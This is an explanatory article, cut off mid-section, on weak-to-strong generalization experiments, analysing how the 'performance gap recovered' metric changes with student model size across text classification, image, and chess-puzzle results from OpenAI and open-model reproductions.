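# How recovered performance changes as the student model grows under a fixed weak supervisor

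## How the experiment works and what the recovery figure measures

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large pretrained model is trained on labels from a smaller, less accurate model and ends up more accurate than the smaller model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and set out the experiment that later work has largely copied. Their motive was a problem in AI safety. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs and training the model to produce outputs like those rated highly. This method depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. When a model is more capable than its raters, their ratings contain mistakes, and developers need to know whether the model will learn what the raters meant or learn the mistakes too. The OpenAI group simulated this situation, using a small language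 model in place of the human raters and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

Experimenters can vary the size of either model. Keeping the supervisor fixed while the student grows most closely resembles the problem of people supervising stronger models, because human raters will stay roughly as they are while models improve. In the 2023 experiments, the share of ability recovered rose with student size on text classification, fell on chess puzzles and stayed low on reward modeling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. These results are hard to interpret without knowing how the share is computed, because the formula can make it fall even as the student improves.

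### Three training runs for one data point

The first run produces the weak supervisor. The experimenter finetunes a small pretrained model on correct labels for the task (that is, trains it further on a comparatively small dataset) and records its predictions on examples it did not train on. These predictions are the weak labels. They have to come from new examples because a model can fit its training examples closely, so its labels for those would hide its real error rate. In the second run, the experimenter finetunes a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels only. In the third run, the experimenter starts again from the same pretrained student and finetunes it on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect supervision. For chess, Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, collected its moves on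 another 50,000, trained the student on those moves and tested on 5,000 more.

Write w for the supervisor's score, s for the student's and c for the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

A student that performs as well as its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches its ceiling scores 1, or 100%. The figure is negative when the student performs worse than its supervisor, and it would exceed 1 if the student performed better when trained on weak labels than on correct ones.

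PGR is a ratio, so it does not measure how many points the student gained. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) ran the three-run design with openly available models on SciQ, a set of science questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor (64.7% accuracy), a student of 14 billion parameters reached 77.9% against a ceiling of 93.4%, a gain of 13.2 points and a PGR of 46%. With a better supervisor at 83.8%, the same student model reached 88.1%, a gain of only 4.3 points, but the PGR was 45%. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) separates the question of whether the student beats the supervisor from the question of how much of the gap it recovers. PGR measures the second, and only its sign is relevant to the first.

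In a student-size sweep, the experimenter does the first run once and repeats the second and third runs at each size. Every student therefore trains on the same weak labels, and w is constant for the whole curve. The loss, the number of passes through the data, the stopping rule, and the number of weak labels should also stay constant. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simple regression models and concludes that the number of teacher-labeled examples by itself affects whether the student outperforms the teacher, with an intermediate number doing better than a very large one. If larger students also received more labels, the sweep would mix the effect of student size with the effect of label count.

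Burns and colleagues used the same naive finetuning recipe within each task, but the recipe differed between tasks. They trained text classifiers for two passes over the data, with early stopping based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. They trained chess students for five passes and reward models for one, both without early stopping. Comparing the three curves therefore partly compares these recipes as well.

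### Why a student might beat its supervisor

The loss trains the student to reproduce the weak labels, and Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data this should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The student can therefore outperform the supervisor only by disagreeing with it. The gain, s − w, equals the share of test examples where the student is right and the supervisor wrong, minus the share where the student is wrong and the supervisor right.

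Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that pretraining has already taught the student most of what the task requires. On this view, the weak labels show the student which task is wanted, and rough labels may be enough for that. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a mathematical model of this idea, in which each task has an easy component, specific to that task, and a hard component that many tasks share. The student learns the hard component in pretraining and can then learn the easy one even from a teacher whose labels are imperfect. According to the same analysis, too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard component.

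Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of pretraining directly. They took 154 snapshots saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, two open language models, and trained a new output layer on each snapshot with labels from a supervisor of about one billion parameters. The students had to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. Those built on the earliest snapshots, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones beat it, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. Each model's parameter count stayed the same throughout, so size alone cannot explain why the later students did better than the supervisor. In most experiments that vary student size, though, larger students have also had more pretraining compute, so size and pretraining increase together.

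A second explanation is that the supervisor's errors largely cancel out over many examples if they follow no pattern the student can detect, so the correct pattern remains. Burns and colleagues checked this with simple classifiers on SciQ. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they instead used equally accurate labels from a supervisor built on a subset of the student's input features, the student could reproduce every mistake and the gain nearly vanished.

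The supervisor may also contribute knowledge of its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ask how a student at 60% accuracy and a supervisor at 70% can yield a trained student at 75%, and answer that the two know different things. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 text tasks, with a loss that adds weight to the student's own confident answers, and sorted the test questions by which models had answered correctly. The trained student was correct on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, which the supervisor's knowledge cannot explain. It was also correct on 42.2% of the questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right. Goel and colleagues attribute this second figure to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of it would probably appear anyway, because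 the trained student and the ceiling model are finetuned from the same model, and two such finetunings rarely miss exactly the same questions.

In their data, a student that combined all the knowledge of the supervisor and the ceiling model would score 2.9 points above the usual ceiling. If they are even partly right, the ceiling is misnamed, because PGR compares the student with one particular training run, which is not an upper limit on what the student could achieve.

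### When PGR rises with student size

Take two students under one supervisor, the second larger than the first, and suppose that both beat the supervisor and that both ceilings lie above it. The larger student has the higher PGR when

(s₂ − w) / (c₂ − w) > (s₁ − w) / (c₁ − w)

which rearranges to

(s₂ − w) / (s₁ − w) > (c₂ − w) / (c₁ − w)

For PGR to rise, the student's lead over the supervisor must therefore grow by a larger factor than the ceiling's lead does. If the ceiling's lead doubles and the student's lead grows by half, PGR falls by a quarter even though the student has improved.

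Burns and colleagues ran one such experiment in image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that labeled pictures from the ImageNet collection with 56.6% accuracy. The students were a ResNet-50 and a more capable ViT-B/8, both pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The researchers froze each network, trained a simple classifier on its internal representations using 40,000 pictures that AlexNet had labeled, and tested it on 10,000 others.

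| Student | Supervisor w | Student s | Ceiling c | s − w | c − w | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 18.3 | 41.5% |

The ViT student was 3.5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 student, but its PGR was 16 points lower. PGR fell because the student's lead over AlexNet grew by a factor of about 1.9, while the ceiling's lead grew by a factor of about 2.6. The student's 3.5-point gain was only 31% of the 11.2-point rise in the ceiling, well below the ResNet-50's PGR of 57.8%. Anyone choosing a model to use would still choose the ViT, since it is more accurate. Its lower PGR means that it recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet and its own ceiling.

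However, the two networks differ in architecture as well as size, and the ResNet-50 classifier trained for 20 passes, versus 5 for the ViT. The comparison shows that accuracy and PGR can move in opposite directions, but it is poor evidence about the effect of size alone.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so on an easy task the ceiling eventually stops rising, and the inequality then implies that any further gain by the student raises PGR. On a task where the ceiling is still rising steeply, PGR could fall even if the student improved at the same pace. If the ceiling falls as models grow, as it did on some of the OpenAI text datasets, PGR can rise without any change in the student's performance.

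Whether PGR rises or falls as the student grows can depend on the scale used to measure performance. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes PGR in terms of error instead of accuracy. This gives the same PGR if error is 100% minus accuracy, because shifting or rescaling every score leaves the ratio unchanged, but a nonlinear scale can change it. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, a small student 80% under a ceiling of 90%, and a large student 90% under a ceiling of 99%. In accuracy, PGR rises from 67% to 77%. But the small student makes twice as many errors as its ceiling model, while the large student makes ten times as many. Measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), PGR falls from 55% to 43%. A rising PGR curve therefore needs more caution near perfect accuracy than in the middle of the range.

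### Small gaps make the figure unstable

When the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling, the denominator c − w is small, so small differences in the student's accuracy change the PGR a lot. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example from the classification of Amazon product reviews, in which a Qwen2.5 language model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a version with 7 billion. The supervisor scored 67.71% and the ceiling 69.42%, a gap of 1.71 points. Plain finetuning on weak labels brought the student to 68.61%, 0.9 points above the supervisor, which gives a PGR of 53%. A different method, which combines three supervisors by a Bayesian estimate of their confidence, left the student at 63.23%, about 4.5 points below the supervisor, which gives a PGR of about −263%.

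With a gap that small, each point of student accuracy changes PGR by 58 percentage points. The Bayesian method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 points across repeated runs, which corresponds to 26 points of PGR. On another task in the same paper, recognizing animals in camera-trap photographs, the supervisor and ceiling are 51 points apart. The same shortfall there would have produced a PGR of about −9%.

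In a sweep, the smallest students are closest in size to the supervisor, so they tend to have the smallest gaps and the least reliable PGRs. An error in the supervisor's score, w, is worse than an error in any single student's score because it shifts every point on the curve, and it shifts the points with small gaps most. A bend at the left of the curve may reflect little more than such errors. If the ceiling falls below the supervisor's score, the denominator becomes negative and PGR loses its usual meaning.

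### The starting score

PGR is calculated from the supervisor's score, the student's final score and the ceiling, so it leaves out the student's score before training on weak labels, z. Experimenters usually measure z by prompting the pretrained model with the question alone (zero-shot) or with a few solved examples (few-shot). If the supervisor scores 80%, the student finishes at 85% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 50%. That figure is the same whether the student started at 70% and gained 15 points from the weak labels or started at 85% and gained nothing.

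Inserting z into the formula separates the two contributions:

PGR = (z − w) / (c − w) + (s − z) / (c − w)

The first term is the PGR that the student would have had with no training on weak labels, and the second is what the training added. Goel and colleagues publish the averages needed to calculate both. Their students started at 75.1%, and the supervisors scored 4.1 points above that starting score, the trained students 7.4 points above it and the ceilings 11.2 points above it. PGR computed from these averages is 46%, made up of −58% for the starting position and +104% for the training. Training on the weak labels therefore raised the students' average score from below that of their supervisors to above it.

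A sweep over student sizes needs to include the starting score, z, because z changes with size. If training on weak labels added nothing at any size, PGR would still vary as pretraining changed z and c, and it might well rise. This is plausible. On seven text datasets, Burns and colleagues found that prompting worked badly at most model sizes and then improved sharply, until for the largest models prompting with five correctly labeled examples was competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. On chess, they found that students of much weaker supervisors sometimes scored below the same pretrained model with no finetuning, which makes the second term negative for those students.

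Some papers report the pretrained student's accuracy. *EnsemW2S* (2025), for example, lists it in the same table as the accuracies of the supervisor, the trained student and the ceiling. *Discrepancies are Virtue* adds another reference point, a strong model trained directly on the limited set of correct labels. If that model does better than the weakly supervised student, it would have been better to train on the labels directly than to use weak supervision.

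The starting score, z, depends on how the experimenter words the prompt. A poor prompt can make a capable model score low, so z is better read as a lower bound on what the student already knew. The DINO networks hardly have a starting score, because they had no classifier until the experiment added one.

### The models behind the 2023 curves

Burns and colleagues ran their language-model sweeps on unreleased base models from the GPT-4 family, which had not been trained as chat assistants. These models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining dataset. The series does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a small member of the series. The largest model took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. The plots show student size as pretraining compute, expressed as a fraction of GPT-4's.

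These students suit a size sweep unusually well because they come from one lineage and differ mainly in scale, unlike the two image networks above. They also cover a range of sizes, so they can show a trend that a single pair of models could not. However, outsiders cannot repeat the runs. Most of the values for individual student sizes appear only as points on plotted curves, and the plots label the text datasets with code numbers in random order. For text classification, the main curve is also a median across 22 datasets, and a median of PGRs need not equal the PGR of the median accuracies. The plots show each curve's direction and approximate height, but readers cannot recover s − w and c − w from them precisely enough to tell how much of a change came from the student and how much from its ceiling.

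## Text classification: recovery rises with student size

Burns and colleagues found the rising curve for text classification on 22 public datasets, drawn mostly from established tests of language understanding. Besides SciQ, they include BoolQ, which contains questions about a passage, and PIQA and HellaSwag, which test common sense about everyday situations. In SST-2 the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. Four of the datasets come from ETHICS and consist of short moral judgements. A model pretrained on a large part of the internet has probably been trained on much of this material in some form, and the leading explanation of the rising curve depends on that.

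### One format for 22 datasets

The researchers converted every dataset to yes/no questions. They turned each multiple-choice question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model judged whether that answer was correct. They kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers per question, so a question with one correct answer out of four yielded two items. If one label still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped items with that label until the two labels were equally common. Guessing therefore scores 50% on every dataset.

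The yes/no format affects how much a student can gain by disagreeing with its supervisor. With only two labels, a student that rejects a wrong label is automatically right. In chess, where a position usually allows dozens of moves, a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and play a different bad one. Burns and colleagues report no runs on the original multiple-choice versions of the tasks, so it is unclear how much the yes/no format contributed to the rise in recovery with student size.

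For each dataset, the researchers trained the supervisor on half of the training examples and had it label the other half, keeping items about the same question or passage in the same half. To turn a language model into a classifier, they replaced its last layer, which scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), with a layer that has two outputs. They trained for at most two passes over the data and used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop early. Someone supervising a superhuman model could use the same rule, since it needs no correct labels. Stopping at the best point according to correct labels would have raised PGR by about 10 percentage points, because students pick up more of the supervisor's mistakes as training goes on.

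The weak labels in these experiments are "soft": the student receives the supervisor's probability for each answer, not just the more likely answer. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of p and the student gives it q, the student's loss on that item is the cross-entropy

CE(q, p) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when q equals p. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the loss therefore trains the student to do the same and penalizes it for higher confidence, even when "yes" is correct.

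Soft labels help if the supervisor tends to be unsure where it is wrong, because an unsure label pulls the student less strongly towards a mistake. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning the supervisor's confidence roughly matched how often it was right. They also tried training students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

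### The rising median

For a given supervisor, PGR rose with student size. It exceeded 20% even when a very weak supervisor supervised a student with many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, and it often exceeded 50% for the largest students. PGR also rose with supervisor size. Naive finetuning gave a median PGR of about 25% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The same paper's introduction gives recovery as about half when a "GPT-2-level" model supervises GPT-4, so either that supervisor is larger than the smallest in the series or the summary is imprecise.

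Tuning is unlikely to have produced the high recovery at the right of the curve. The group tuned its methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out GPT-4 and most of the other datasets.

The published curve shows the median PGR across 22 datasets at each student size, so it can rise even if PGR falls on most of them. Suppose a small student has PGRs of 20%, 40% and 60% on three datasets, and a larger student has 10%, 50% and 55% on the same datasets. The median rises from 40% to 50%, although PGR falls on two of the three.

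Burns and colleagues also plotted the accuracy curves for each dataset separately, identifying the datasets only by code numbers. On some datasets, unlike in the median, the ceiling fell as models grew, which can raise PGR even if the student's accuracy stays the same. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, two students of different sizes both score 70%, and the ceiling is 80% for the smaller student and 75% for the larger, PGR rises from 50% to 67%. Datasets like these may have raised the median PGR, and Burns and colleagues don't report a median that excludes them.

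The best source for results on named datasets is a later reproduction by EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models. It used one pair, a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student, on the same 22 datasets and a few additions. On three of the ETHICS datasets and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored almost perfectly. This left no gap to recover, so PGR on those four datasets is not meaningful for this pair. The supervisor's score on OpenBookQA is surprising for such a small model, and is more likely due to some accidental cue in the formatted data than to real command of the subject.

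### The confidence loss

Naive finetuning pulls the student towards every weak label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues tried to weaken this pull with what they call an auxiliary confidence loss, which also trains the student towards its own current answers. For each batch of examples, the training program does the following:

1. The student computes f(x), its probability of "yes", for every example x in the batch.
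2. The program sets a threshold t so that exactly half of these probabilities lie above it.
3. It turns each probability into a definite answer, f̂(x), which is 1 if f(x) is above t and 0 otherwise.
4. It trains the student on a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, where f_w(x) is the weak label:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

The weight α starts at 0, rises steadily over the first fifth of training, and then stays at its maximum, which is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others.

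Training on this sum is the same as training on the single target (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Under naive finetuning the target is 0.3, which pushes the student towards "no". With α at 0.5 the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less sure but still answers "yes". With α at 0.75 the target is 0.825, so the student becomes slightly surer.

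Once α reaches 0.5, a weak label can no longer move the blended target to the other side of 0.5 from the student's own answer. If the student answers "yes", the target is at least 0.5 even when the weak label is a confident "no". The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early in training, while α is small. After that, the loss largely reinforces the student's existing answers, which should help a student that is mostly right by then and harm one that is mostly wrong.

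The confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students, but far better for large students with much smaller supervisors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap, even under the smallest supervisors. The method helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where ceiling performance fell as the student grew. Students trained with the confidence loss also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

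Two details of the method complicate the comparison. The maximum α was higher for the largest students, so some of their gain with the confidence loss may come from the heavier weight rather than from their size. The threshold rule also supplies information that is not in the weak labels, namely that half of the correct answers are "yes". The researchers found that this balancing made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few cases. Balancing is practical only for classification with few labels, so the method does not carry over directly to tasks such as writing text.

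Tests with open models have found much smaller effects. EleutherAI compared the confidence loss with ordinary cross-entropy on the 21 datasets where its models had not reached near-perfect scores. The confidence loss did better on 16 of them, but a paired t-test gave p = 0.135 and a rank test p = 0.079, which is weak evidence of any benefit. Jeon and colleagues tried it on text, using test examples from a different distribution than the training data. With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, naive finetuning had a PGR of 10.9% and the confidence loss 0.5%. With Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 7 billion, the figures were 30.4% and 17.6%. The gaps between supervisor and ceiling were only about 4 points, so these differences in PGR correspond to roughly half a point of accuracy.

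These results are consistent with the GPT-4 result, because the open students are much smaller. EleutherAI placed its own pair on OpenAI's plots by assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On those assumptions, Llama 3 8B used about 16 millionths of GPT-4's compute. The confidence loss also makes little difference in that region of OpenAI's plots. The estimate is rough, but even if it is far off, Llama 3 8B used far less compute than the largest students in the 2023 series.

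EleutherAI also tried two rounds of having the student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels. It tried other losses as well, and used simple classifiers trained on the student's internal activations to filter or replace the weak labels. None of these methods consistently improved performance. The group suggests that naive finetuning may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the remaining gap to the ceiling comes mostly from what a model learns from correct labels during finetuning, and a PGR below 100% would not mean that weak supervision had failed to draw out what the student already knew.

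### What large students know before training

The confidence loss can only help a student whose own answers are better than its supervisor's, so its success with large students suggests that they had already learned the tasks in pretraining. Burns and colleagues found more direct evidence by prompting models with short instructions, such as to respond with 1 if the answer to a science question is correct and with 0 otherwise. At the largest sizes, five correctly labeled examples were enough to make prompting competitive with finetuning. Five examples can show a model what kind of answer the user wants but can hardly teach it science or reading comprehension, so the largest models must already have had most of the necessary knowledge.

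The researchers repeated the five-example test with labels from the weak supervisor. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, so wrong examples in the prompt affect even a very capable model. Small students did worse with these prompts than after naive finetuning on weak labels. The largest students did as well or better with the prompts, even though finetuning used thousands of weak labels and two passes of training. This would be expected if a large student mainly uses weak labels to identify the task. Finetuning with the confidence loss was generally better than prompting for these students.

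A second test used linear probes on the student's internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. If it can find the correct answer, the model already represents that answer in an accessible form. A probe's accuracy is therefore one measure of salience, which is how readily the model's internal representations yield the concept that the task asks for. Averaged over a subset of the datasets, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy, and finetuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. After the model was finetuned on weak labels, a probe trained on correct labels reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap between the other two results.

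Training on weak labels made the correct answers easier to find in the student's activations, even though some of the labels were wrong. The 78% is also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers after naive finetuning on weak labels, so the activations contained information about the correct answer that the outputs did not fully reflect. The final probe needs correct labels, so the procedure can be used to examine the student but does not solve the supervision problem. The three percentages are averages that do not compare student sizes, so they support the idea that pretraining supplies the knowledge but do not show that larger students have more of it.

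In another experiment, the researchers varied student size but froze the pretrained networks of both supervisors and students. They trained only new output layers, using correct labels for the supervisors and weak labels for the students. Accuracy was lower than with full finetuning, but the trends across student sizes were similar. The pattern can therefore appear even when weak labels cannot change a student's internal representations.

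### Training only on examples that small models get right

A weak supervisor gets some labels wrong, and the ones it gets right tend to be on easier examples. Burns and colleagues separated these two problems by training models on easy examples with entirely correct labels.

The researchers defined an example's difficulty as the pretraining compute of the smallest model that, along with every larger model in the series, got the example right without having trained on it. If there are four models in order of size and all but the second answer correctly, the example gets the third model's compute as its difficulty, because the second model's failure rules out the first. The researchers then built training subsets of equal size, each limited to examples at or below a difficulty cutoff. They trained students on these subsets with correct labels and tested them on the full range of difficulty.

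Accuracy generally increased as the training set included harder examples. Training only on easy examples therefore lowered a student's accuracy even when every label was correct, by an amount that depended on the student's size. Large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full test. Small models improved at first as the difficulty cutoff rose, then got worse, generally once the training set included examples that were too hard for them to fit. Large students seem able to generalize from easy examples to harder ones, which would make recovery rise with student size even if the supervisor's mistakes had no effect.

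The team ran a rougher version in which GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier, and the researchers turned these comparisons into ratings like those used for chess players. They then trained students on only the easiest 30% or 50% of examples, with correct labels. Accuracy rose more steeply with student size than in the main weak-label experiments. The team considers these results preliminary because the ratings may be noisy. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, though the extra context can make them easier for a small model. Noisy ratings would let some hard examples into the easy set, making generalization from easy to hard look simpler than it is.

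All these tests fit the explanation that large students learned most of the text tasks in pretraining. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that questions similar to SciQ's appear in GPT-4's pretraining data. But if large students do well because people have already written the answers down, recovery might not rise with student size on tasks that no human can do, which are the tasks that matter for supervising superhuman models.

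### Open models give a mixed picture

None of the open-model runs described here reproduces the steady rise in OpenAI's median PGR. EleutherAI found a positive PGR on all 21 of its informative datasets, which confirms that the basic effect occurs outside OpenAI's models. But it used only one supervisor and one student, so its results cannot show how PGR changes with student size. It also measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one. PGR calculated from AUC need not match PGR calculated from accuracy, so EleutherAI's results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Goel and colleagues trained 12 model pairs on text tasks, but all the students had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show the trend.

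*EnsemW2S* mainly presents a method for combining several weak supervisors, but as a baseline it also trained students of different sizes on labels from a single supervisor. The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two sets of science questions: Quartz, which offers two answers per question, and ARC, which usually offers four. Both sets kept their multiple-choice form. In the random split, the supervisor's and the student's training questions were equally hard. In the easy-to-hard split, the supervisor trained on easy questions and then labeled hard ones for the student, and both models were tested on hard questions.

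The table gives baseline PGRs calculated from the published accuracies, each an average over three runs. It omits students with 160 million parameters, whose ceilings were at most about a point above the supervisor's score.

| Dataset and split | Supervisor | 410M student | 1B student | 1.4B student | 2.8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz, random | 70M | 5% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Quartz, random | 160M | −2% | −2% | −2% | 0% |
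| Quartz, random | 410M | – | −75% | −36% | −17% |
| Quartz, random | 1B | – | – | −46% | −5% |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 70M | −16% | −1% | −1% | 0% |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 160M | 0% | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 410M | – | −7% | 18% | 18% |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 1B | – | – | 19% | 21% |
| ARC, random | 70M | 59% | 52% | 66% | 60% |
| ARC, random | 160M | 67% | 58% | 79% | 60% |
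| ARC, random | 410M | – | 34% | 49% | 40% |
| ARC, random | 1B | – | – | −4% | 36% |

On the random split of Quartz, the two smallest supervisors performed at about chance, so their labels carried almost no information, and their students also stayed near 50%. Under the 410M supervisor, larger students did no better. Their accuracies were 56.2%, 56.3% and 55.7%, against 58% to 60% for the supervisor. PGR still rose from −75% to −17% because the ceiling rose from 63.4% to 73.4%, which made a similar shortfall a smaller fraction of a larger gap.

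Even the direction of that curve depends on which questions are used to measure the supervisor's accuracy. The 410M supervisor answered about 59% of the test questions correctly, but only about 56% of the questions it labeled for the students. With the second figure as w in the formula, PGR falls with student size, from 9% to 5% to −1%. Standard errors of up to 1.3 points on the accuracies add further uncertainty.

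The easy-to-hard split of Quartz comes closest to the OpenAI result. Under the 410M supervisor, student accuracy rose from 50.7% to 53.7% and then 54.5%, while PGR rose from −7% to 18% and stayed there. Under the 1B supervisor, PGR was nearly level, at 19% and 21%. Under the 160M supervisor, PGR peaked at 20% with the 1B student and then fell, but that supervisor scored slightly below 50%, so students could learn little from its labels.

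On ARC the PGRs are much higher, show no consistent trend and have little to do with the weak labels. The 2.8B student reached 30.9% under the 70M supervisor, 31.0% under the 160M and 31.2% under the 410M. All three supervisors had labeled the student's training questions with about 24% to 26% accuracy, no better than guessing. A student cannot learn science from such labels, so its lead over the supervisor must come almost entirely from pretraining. The published tables list no starting scores for the Pythia students, but those scores probably account for most of the apparent recovery on ARC. On the easy-to-hard split of ARC, PGR is not informative because most models scored below 25% and several ceilings were lower than the supervisor's score.

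More capable open models beat their supervisors on the same questions, though weak labels account for only part of the gain. In another *EnsemW2S* experiment, Qwen2.5-3B supervised Qwen2.5-7B on random splits. On Quartz, the supervisor scored 81.25%, the student 84.95% and the ceiling 88.78%, for a PGR of 49%. The PGR on ARC was 51%. But these students trained on both the weak labels and the supervisor's correctly labeled examples. Students trained on the correctly labeled examples alone reached 83.47% on Quartz and 56.04% on ARC, so adding weak labels raised accuracy by only 1.5 and 0.7 points.

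The SciQ experiments in the same paper used the OpenAI group's released code with GPT-2 models of several sizes and one model from another family, Qwen-1.8B. The single-supervisor results appear only as plots. In them, Qwen-1.8B had a lower PGR than GPT-2-xl, a model of about the same size, although Qwen-1.8B's ceiling was much higher. This runs against the idea that more capable students recover more. The experimenters conclude that capability is a better measure of a student than parameter count. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of capability or pretraining data on PGR.

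## Chess puzzles: recovery falls with student size

On chess puzzles, unlike in text classification, Burns and colleagues found that larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap under a given supervisor. They used the same family of models and the same three training runs for both tasks. Part of the fall comes from the formula, because the ceiling rises with model size on chess puzzles. The rest reflects how little the larger students gained from the weak labels, and some of them solved puzzles worse after training than before.

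### The task

The puzzles come from the chess website lichess.org. The model reads the moves of a game so far, in standard chess notation, and must write the best next move. Many solutions are several moves long, but Burns and colleagues asked for just the first move and marked it correct only if it matched the listed one.

Each puzzle has a difficulty rating on the Elo scale, the system used to rank chess players. Lichess treats every attempt as a game between a person and the puzzle, so a puzzle's rating rises when people fail to solve it. In one easy puzzle, rated 695, the record ends with White's 22nd move, Rc1 (rook to c1). The answer is Qxc1+, in which Black's queen captures the rook and gives check. If White's bishop takes the queen, Black's rook delivers checkmate on White's back rank. In a hard puzzle, rated 2253, the record runs to Black's 41st move and the answer is Qf5, a queen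 move that neither captures a piece nor gives check. The prompt contains no diagram, so the model has to use the list of moves to work out where the pieces are.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of roughly 30 legal moves per position. A random legal move would therefore be right about 3% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess on the yes/no text tasks.

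The supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles. The text experiments used soft labels, but a weak label on chess is the supervisor's most likely move. Even when the supervisor gives three moves similar probabilities, the label is just one of them, and the loss trains the student towards it at full strength. Keeping only the labels on which the supervisor was most confident helped when the labels were very poor, but not otherwise, as on text.

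### Why the recovered share falls

For any one supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and the students' accuracy curves looked flat. PGR was much higher with larger supervisors, and exceeded 40% in some cases where the student was only a little larger than the supervisor.

PGR can fall like this just because the ceiling rises, even if the students' accuracy stays the same. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and its students solve 25% whatever their size, while the ceiling rises from 32% to 45% and then to 60%. The students always score 5 points above the supervisor, but PGR drops from 42% to 20% and then to 12.5%.

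On chess puzzles, the student's lead over the supervisor did not grow as fast as the ceiling's lead. The students' accuracy flattened as they became much larger than their supervisor, and Burns and colleagues note that it might even fall at the largest sizes. If the largest student in the example solved only 23% of the puzzles, its PGR would be 7.5% instead of 12.5%.

The two causes have different practical consequences. In the AlexNet experiment, the larger student was still the better choice despite its lower PGR. With the smallest chess supervisors, choosing a larger student would have gained almost nothing, and where a curve turns downward, the larger student is worse.

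Ruoss and colleagues also found that larger models can become much better at chess puzzles when their training labels are good. They trained networks from scratch on positions from 10 million games, labelled with evaluations by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. A network with 9 million parameters solved 88.9% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, one with 136 million solved 94.5% and one with 270 million solved 95.4%. They counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct, so these percentages are not comparable with those of Burns and colleagues. Size helped only with enough data. When trained on positions from just 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit. Burns and colleagues finetuned their GPT-4 models on only 50,000 puzzles, so much of the rise in the models' ceiling probably came from what the larger ones had already learned in pretraining.

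### Students that end below their starting score

The pretraining data for these models included records of chess games, but only those by players rated 1800 or higher. The puzzle prompts use the same format, so a pretrained model can attempt a puzzle by continuing the game, without instructions or worked examples. Its accuracy on puzzles attempted this way is its starting score.

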